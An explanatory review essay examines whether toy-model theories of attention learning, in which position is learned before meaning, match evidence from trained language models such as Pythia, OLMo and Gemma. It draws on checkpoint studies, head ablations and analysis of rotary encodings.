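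$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)]\;\mathbb{E}[\sigma_\star'(z_\star)] \neq 0 ,$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_\star$ turn the student's and teacher's scores into outputs, and the primes denote slopes. If the student's output is $z^2$, its average slope is twice the mean score. An early drift of the mean from near 0 to 0.6 would raise the average slope from near 0 to 1.2 and let learning begin. The drift can't change the teacher's factor, however. If the teacher outputs $z_\star^2 - 1$ and its scores average zero, separate weights stay uninformed on the $d^2 \log d$ scale.

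Simulations show the same differences. At $d = 400$, tied weights learned from teachers with linear, quadratic and cubic outputs, while direct optimisation made progress only with the linear teacher. At $d = 800$, separate weights learned the linear task quickly, the quadratic one later and the cubic one last. Xu and colleagues leave the exact time needed for the harder tasks to future work.

Two features of the comparison limit what we can conclude from it about factorisation itself. First, the directly optimised matrix starts with an average eigenvalue of zero. According to the paper's equations, starting it at a positive multiple of the identity would also correlate its scores with those of a tied teacher and let it escape the uninformed start. Second, the quadratic and cubic outputs are unlike attention. Raising one score in a softmax always raises that token's weight, so the average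 slope doesn't vanish. For a single softmax layer whose output is the attention matrix, the same equations predict that even direct optimisation leaves the uninformed start.

### What the training path adds to the minima

Xu and colleagues show that a tied head can start from random weights and recover part of the teacher in a predictable number of examples. For their model, this answers the objection that good results depend on starting with information about the teacher. It doesn't explain why Cui and colleagues' runs from random weights so often missed the semantic minimum, because Xu and colleagues' model has no positional encodings, so training can't get stuck in a positional solution.

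Partial recovery also falls short of the global minimum. Xu and colleagues derive a rate for the remaining training only by assuming that the loss always falls at a rate at least proportional to its distance from the minimum. The student with eigenvalues of 0 and 2 eventually violates this condition because its loss stops falling halfway.

The proofs also assume that sentence length stays fixed as $d$ grows and that every training step uses a fresh sentence of Gaussian tokens. The theory therefore does not describe repeated training on a fixed data set, where the weights become correlated with the examples. The proofs require weight decay above a certain strength to keep the weights bounded, although the weights also stayed bounded in simulations without it. For separate queries and keys, the two matrices must start at slightly different scales, and the loss must have a single stable value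 of the mean score nearby. The training equations cover only score matrices, not the joint training of queries, keys and values in a deep network.

### Equal loss, different attention

Theorists often merge the query and key matrices for convenience, as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) does, but this changes the course of training. Merging can also change where a trained head attends, even when it does not affect the loss.

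Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, trained single-layer networks to predict the next token in artificial sequences. Some tokens identified the correct answer, as "cat" would in "cat sat on the mat" if sentences about cats always ended in "mat". Others, such as "sat" and "on", appeared in every kind of sequence. The researchers compared four versions of the network. The query and key matrices were either merged or separate, and so were the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it.

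All four versions predicted almost perfectly, but they distributed attention differently. Networks with merged value and output matrices put most of their attention on the informative tokens. Networks with all matrices separate made many correct predictions while putting little attention on those tokens.

A difference in learning speed explains this. If a single weight $s$ is the product of two equal factors, gradient descent on the factors changes $s$ $2|s|$ times as fast as gradient descent on $s$ itself. At $s = 0.01$ the factorised weight learns 50 times more slowly, and at $s = 2$ it learns four times faster. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove a matrix version of this rule for factors that start in balance. Separate value and output matrices therefore learn faster as they grow, and the model soon predicts well from a blurred average of the text, after which sharper attention hardly lowers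 the loss.

To isolate this effect, the researchers fixed the share of attention on informative tokens and trained only the value and output weights. With separate matrices, a share of 0.2 was enough to bring the loss close to zero, and the benefit of sharpening faded at about 0.4. With merged matrices, the benefit persisted over a much wider range. Raising the learning rate of the query and key weights sharpened attention in all four versions. Changes in parameterisation and relative learning speed also altered attention but left accuracy about the same in real-text tasks on hate speech, subject–verb agreement and question answering.

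## Checking a toy model against trained language models

Roughly as the press told it, Cui and colleagues found that models use position first and meaning later. Their equations support a version of this for one small attention head. To judge whether it also holds for a language model, one can go through four steps:

1. Name the quantity that the toy model predicts, and what that quantity depends on.
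2. Find something measurable in the trained network that should behave the same way.
3. Put the parts that the theorist removed back one at a time, and check whether the prediction survives.
4. Look for a prediction that could fail, ideally one that nobody would have made without the toy model.

### What "first" refers to

The toy model predicts the overlaps $\theta$ and $m$ for a given amount of data, so "first" means "with less data". The model doesn't cover two other possible meanings, "earlier in the training of one network" and "in the lower layers".

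A direct test would be to train the same language model fully on larger and larger text collections and look for a sudden change in how its heads attend. The studies below instead examine either finished models or checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during a single training run. Later checkpoints have been trained on more text, so they are a reasonable substitute, but a head that has learned one method may keep using it after another has become better.

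### Moving the words around

The overlap $\theta$ compares the student's weights with the teacher's, so it can't be computed for a language model trained on ordinary text, which has no teacher. Researchers instead classify an attention head by how its attention shifts when words change position.

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) swap blocks of text to test whether an attention head follows position or content. Suppose a head gives two blocks average weights of 0.08 and 0.02. If the weights at those two positions stay the same after the swap, the head follows position. If they become 0.02 and 0.08, the weights have moved with the words, so the head follows content, which the researchers call symbolic behaviour. Each head gets two scores, which are the cosine similarities between its new weights and each of these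 patterns. The position-following head in this example scores 1 for position and 0.47 for content.

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 on both, and Urrutia and colleagues prove that only a nearly even spread can come close to satisfying both definitions. Attention is nearly even before training, so a head starts with a high positional score because it has learned nothing. Tracking that score alone would therefore make position appear to come first in every model.

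They applied the test to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, using prompts that list 256 people and their favourite colours and then ask about one of them. Heads in the early layers mostly followed position, and heads in the late layers mostly followed content. This gives the claim some support if "first" means "in the lower layers". But the scores also depended on where the person in the question appeared in the list. Content-following dominated for the first person, and the balance gradually reversed towards the end. The labels describe how a head behaves on a particular text, and that behaviour can change with the text.

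Inserting words is another way to distinguish heads that attend by position from heads that attend by content. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how models in the Pythia family settle the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, two heads in the same layer attended from "lamb" to the word before it, and both appeared to be picking out the clue to its meaning. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of". The second head had been following position, even though it gave the clue an average attention weight of 0.76 in the original sentences.

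Even the first head attended to only some kinds of clue. When the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", an almost entirely different set of heads attended to it. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that handled both changes.

### How rotary encodings mix position and content

The toy model adds a positional vector to each token, so the attention score contains a separate term that compares positions. Gemma, Qwen and Llama models use rotary encodings (RoPE) instead. These split each query and key into pairs of entries and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *LLM Biases* (2026) writes the resulting score as a sum of cosines, which in the notation used here is

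$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_f a^{(f)}_{ij} \cos\!\big(\theta_f\,(i-j) + \psi^{(f)}_{ij}\big), \qquad \theta_f = 10{,}000^{-2f/d_k} .$$

The amplitude $a$ and the phase $\psi$ depend on the two words, and the rest of the cosine depends on the distance between them. (The frequencies $\theta_f$ are unrelated to the overlap $\theta$.) Every term depends on both content and distance, so the score has no purely positional part, and there is no fixed encoding vector for computing the overlap $m$.

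The frequencies partly separate position from content. With $d_k = 64$, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token. Moving a word by three places can change its cosine from 1 to −0.99, so this pair is very sensitive to position. The slowest pair turns by only 0.00013 radians per token. Moving a word by 1,000 places changes the cosine only from 1 to 0.99, so this pair responds almost entirely to content. *AdaRoPE* (2026) notes that setting all frequencies to zero removes the positional signal.

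Trained heads use the frequencies in roughly this way. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that heads in Gemma 7B that attend to the current or previous token rely on the highest frequencies. Urrutia and colleagues (2025) refined this by measuring all heads. They found that low frequencies are associated with content and moderately high ones with position, while at the highest frequencies some heads spread their attention evenly.

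To test whether the frequency causes the behaviour, they trained one-head models that had a single frequency each. The models failed to pick out a symbol by its place in the list when the frequency was too low, and failed to find a symbol by matching when it was too high. Some tasks need both abilities. To find the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, a model must match the symbol and also favour later positions. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a simple head that does this is neither purely positional nor purely content-based. One nonzero frequency plus a frequency of zero is enough, so a rotary head can combine the two methods, whereas each of the two main solutions in the toy model of Cui and colleagues relies on only one.

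One recent design, multi-head latent attention, separates content and position again by sending content through a compressed channel and position through a rotary part. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the compressed channel. They recovered 99–100% as much about named entities as from the full token vectors, but placed a token in the correct one of 16 position ranges only 13–22% of the time. The paper describes this as near chance, but chance would be about 6%, so the channel carries some positional information. Even so, such a model would be a good place to look for the toy model's two solutions, because it restores something like a separate positional term.

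### Which kind appears first in pretraining

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked attention heads in three language models, each with a billion active parameters, at about ten checkpoints per model. Previous-token heads attend by position, while induction heads, which match repeated words, attend by content. The table shows how many tokens each model had been trained on at the first checkpoint that met each milestone.

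| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
| At least half of all heads attend chiefly to the first token | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

In OLMo, content heads seem to appear well before position heads, but the comparison is between 3 heads of one kind and 30 of the other, and the two kinds had to pass different thresholds. An induction head usually relies on a previous-token head, so OLMo probably had at least one previous-token head by 23 billion tokens. The order is also unclear in the other two models. Xu's Pythia checkpoints jump from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, and both kinds of head appeared in between. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and both kinds were already present by then.

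Howe found that the previous-token head formed before induction in public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo. This order fits "position first", but the induction head depends on the previous-token head, which explains the order without any competition between two minima.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the claim. Heads that always attend to the first token, regardless of the text, are following position, yet in OLMo and OLMoE they became common only after ten to twenty times as much training as induction heads needed. In OLMo their share rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but there are no measurements between the two checkpoints, so the rise could also have been fast but smooth. These heads never appeared in the two lowest layers, which also complicates the idea that lower layers follow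 position and higher layers follow content.

The two heads in Pythia-14M also became important in the opposite order. Rivière and Trott disabled each head at every checkpoint by setting its query and key matrices to zero. Disabling the content-following head did more damage early in training, and disabling the position-following head did more later. The models' overall handling of ambiguous words improved abruptly around steps 1,000 and 2,000 (2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens).

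The order in which a network learns to attend by position and by content may depend mostly on the task. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer network with one head per layer on two puzzles with the same structure. In the number puzzle, a "2" means "go back two places", and the model has to follow up to four such steps to reach a letter. In the letter puzzle, each pair of letters gives the pair to look for next. The network needed only content-following heads for the letter puzzle, and it learned chains of all lengths at about the same time. For the number puzzle, it also needed position-following heads. The content-following heads, which carry the answer up through the layers, were available early. The position-following heads then appeared one after another as the network mastered one, two, three and four steps.

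One recent study fits the claim if the claim is about training time. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) trained a network to retrieve codewords from earlier in a text. At step 400, the relevant heads attended to a single default position regardless of the text. The paper suggests that this position was either the first token or the most recent one. From step 800, the heads attended to the right codeword, wherever it was.

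### Frequent patterns before rare ones

Some of the evidence for "position first" may instead show that networks learn common patterns before rare ones. *Syntax vs. Semantics*, the 2026 study of variable assignment, explains its results this way. Its "syntax" consists of frequent markers such as "=", and its "semantics" is the link from a variable to its definition, so neither is positional.

The softmax makes the gradient on a token's score proportional to the attention weight the token already has. If a marker's score exceeds the correct variable's by 5, the variable has less than 1% of the attention, and its score barely changes however wrong the prediction is. The model therefore can't learn the link until attention to the marker weakens.

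Experiments on the small network support this. Blocking the gradients from markers or removing the markers from the data made the network learn the links sooner, while adding noise to the gradients from variables delayed learning. Removing frequent function words also sped up learning on a simple natural-language task.

They then looked for the mechanism in larger models. In Pythia-160M, they measured how well each update to the attention weights lined up with the direction that would link a variable to its definition. The alignment was near zero at first, spiked around step 5,000, collapsed, and rose steadily from step 20,000. In two finished models, they disabled the eight heads that attended most strongly to definitions and asked the models to fill in missing variable names:

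| Model and programming language | Intact | Eight random heads disabled | Eight linking heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.295 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.300 | 0.271 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.821 |

The linking heads matter more than random heads in all four cases, though for Llama on Python, the same test on random heads produces more than half as large a drop. The existence of linking heads doesn't show when they formed, so the evidence on timing comes only from the smaller models.

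A sudden change in attention need not be a switch from position to content. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) followed masked language models, which fill in hidden words, and found that they acquired grammar in two abrupt stages. First, attention quickly came to match the grammatical links between words. Then this match levelled off while the loss kept falling and the models showed better grammatical abilities in their output. Both stages remained under continuous measures, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create them.

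### Putting the missing parts back

Cui and colleagues restored four features they had left out of their model: correlations between tokens, a second column in the student's weights, separate queries and keys, and a value matrix. They tested each change separately, with five runs per setting, and started every run near either the positional or the semantic solution. In each case, the lower loss still switched from one solution to the other as the amount of data grew, though the threshold moved, mostly towards more data. These tests show that the switch is fairly robust, but not whether ordinary training would find the better solution or what happens when all four changes are combined.

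The parts still missing from the toy model could matter more. Feed-forward layers can make attention a poor guide to the method a network uses, as in the counting task, where almost fixed attention was enough. Urrutia and colleagues' 2025 paper supports this with a proof that a simple head that attends by position can't retrieve a symbol by matching on its own, but can when followed by a sufficiently general feed-forward network. They call their construction rather artificial.

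A causal mask gives a network information about position even without positional encodings. If the first head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far, token 4 receives a quarter of the first token's value vector and token 100 receives a hundredth. A later layer can compute a token's position from that fraction. That layer's attention would count as semantic under the toy model's definition, because it depends only on the token vectors, even though it follows position.

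The mask can also make a model need a mechanism that the toy doesn't. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain any information about "tea", because "tea" comes later. So a model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name whose vector contains information about tea. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), it first retrieves a pointer to "Tim" and then uses the pointer to fetch the name.

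Next-word prediction provides a much weaker training signal than the toy model's teacher. The toy's student is trained on complete output vectors, which reveal the teacher's attention weights. A language model is trained only on which word came next, and many attention patterns can predict that word equally well, as Vashisht and Ramaswamy found in their small networks. The number of examples the student needs therefore can't be converted into a number of training tokens for a language model.

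Embeddings change during training too. In the toy model, the features that matter have fixed directions in token space, so the student only has to find them. In the small network of *Syntax vs. Semantics*, the gradients on the variables' embeddings stayed low for a long time and then surged, so the features were still forming while attention was learning to use them. A model with learned embeddings can still have a sharp transition, as the copy-head model of Lavie and colleagues does.

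Real text also contains patterns that a network can learn without a teacher. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) uses the word statistics of a large collection of web text to calculate which features the largest terms in the gradient should produce. It then compares these features with the attention heads of Pythia-1.4B. Heads in layer 2 came to resemble the predicted features more slowly than heads in the later layers examined, and heads in the middle of the network were the first to differ from one another. This approach includes natural word statistics and many heads, but it lacks the toy model's exact solution.

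In a model with many heads, the overlap of any single head is less informative. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, 16 times as many as Pythia-14M, and disabling the heads that Rivière and Trott had identified did about 30 times less damage in it than in Pythia-14M. The heads that perform induction also change during training. Xu compared the induction heads present when induction first appeared with those present at the end of training, and only about a third of all these heads were in both groups. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads at first attended to the right token over 150 times as much as to an average token, but they had lost almost all of this preference by the end of training. A model can therefore keep an ability while the heads that produce it are replaced, which a one-head theory can't describe.

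The optimiser may influence which solution a network reaches, although Adam did not reliably lead Cui and colleagues' model to the semantic solution. The optimiser can also change the order in which heads learn, as a Muon-like optimiser does in linear attention. When Troiani and colleagues trained two layers on real text, the layers learned in the opposite order to the one predicted. Predictions about the order of events therefore seem particularly fragile.

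### A prediction about long texts

Urrutia and colleagues (2026) give the best recent example of the fourth step. They built by hand the simplest rotary heads that can solve the two puzzles and calculated how far the correct token's score can exceed the next-highest score.

A head that selects by position has to assign each of $n$ places its own direction on a circle. Neighbouring directions are $2\pi/n$ apart, so the gap in scores is at most about $2\pi^2/n^2$. A head that selects by content only has to distinguish letters, and the number of letters doesn't grow with the length of the text. With eight letters and a slow rotation of $\theta = 0.0027$ radians per token, its gap is at most $1 - \cos(2\pi/8 - n\theta)$. Going from 16 tokens to 100 reduces the maximum gap from 0.077 to 0.002 for the positional head, but only from 0.26 to 0.13 for the content head. Models should therefore handle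 longer texts much better when they can match symbols than when they have to count places.

The 12-layer network behaved as predicted. It stayed above 90% accuracy on the letter puzzle up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, but barely generalized to longer texts on the number puzzle. The researchers also gave one-step versions of both puzzles to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning switched off. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10% on the number puzzle and above 65% on the letter puzzle.

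This is impressive for a theory built on one head with a single frequency, but it confirms only an ordering, not the formula. With the values above, the limit for the letter puzzle falls to zero at about 290 tokens, so the constructed head would fail there. The trained network, which has many frequencies to use, was still doing well at 850. The result for the commercial models could also have other explanations, because counting back 60 places in one go is hard for many reasons and the study doesn't establish that these models use rotary encodings.

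Cui and colleagues' theory predicts that if many copies of a small language model were trained on different amounts of text, the copies near the threshold would fall into two separate groups, one attending by position and the other by content. Each copy would stay in its group as training continued. This result would be harder to explain without the theory. If every copy instead showed a mixture of the two that shifted smoothly with the amount of text, the toy model's two minima would be the wrong description of these language models.

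### The dispute over minimal models

A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, and Cui and colleagues point out that a trained language model has no obvious infinite limit. To tell whether a change is a true phase transition or merely a fast one, they need a highly simplified model that can grow without bound. They cite as a precedent the Ising model, a crude picture of a magnet in which theorists could prove that sharp transitions exist. Predictions for infinite size also tend to match simulations of moderate size, as they did for Cui and colleagues' attention head.

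Researchers can also use a minimal model to learn what to look for in a trained one. In Urrutia and colleagues' one-head construction for picking a symbol by its position, all keys point in the same direction and the queries point in different directions, one for each position. They found the same arrangement in a Gemma-2 head, at a frequency where the head follows position, and in their 12-layer network. Without the construction, it would have been hard to know that this pattern meant anything.

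The attention model's transition is first-order, so one argument from physics for ignoring detail doesn't apply to it. That argument holds near second-order transitions, where very different materials obey the same laws and a crude model can give exactly the right exponents for a real magnet. The location and size of a first-order jump generally depend on the details of the material. Consistent with this, the switch still occurred in the variants that Cui and colleagues tested, but its threshold moved. Whether there is a switch at all depends on the task, and a teacher that mixes position and content inside one softmax can produce a smooth change instead.

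Trained networks are worth studying directly because a large model may not rely on a mechanism that is real in a simple setting. *Mixing Mechanisms* provides the most convincing example. Earlier studies had found that when a language model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and is asked who loves pie, it works out which clause the question is about and retrieves the name by that clause's position in the list. Those studies used real models, but mostly with lists of two or three clauses.

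Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 clauses. They ran each model on two prompts, designed so that each possible mechanism would produce a different answer when they copied an internal vector from one run into the other. The models retrieved by place at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle this explained only about 20% of the answers. The models also used the content of the clause and a direct pointer to the answer, and a description that combined all three mechanisms agreed 95% with the models' output probabilities. The account based on place alone was misleading because it came from prompts that were too simple, and a solvable model simplifies the network as well.

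Studying trained models directly also has weaknesses. Xu's checkpoints were too far apart to show whether position or content came first, and disabling heads in Pythia-410M had little effect even when those heads seemed responsible for the behavior. These studies also rely on artificial prompts, because in natural text nobody knows what a head should attend to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ended up with a minimal model, which replaces billions of weights with three mechanisms. They chose what to leave out after measuring the network, whereas Cui and colleagues chose beforehand so that they could solve the equations. Choosing afterwards makes the mechanisms more likely to be ones the network uses, but the model doesn't predict how much data a network needs before they appear.
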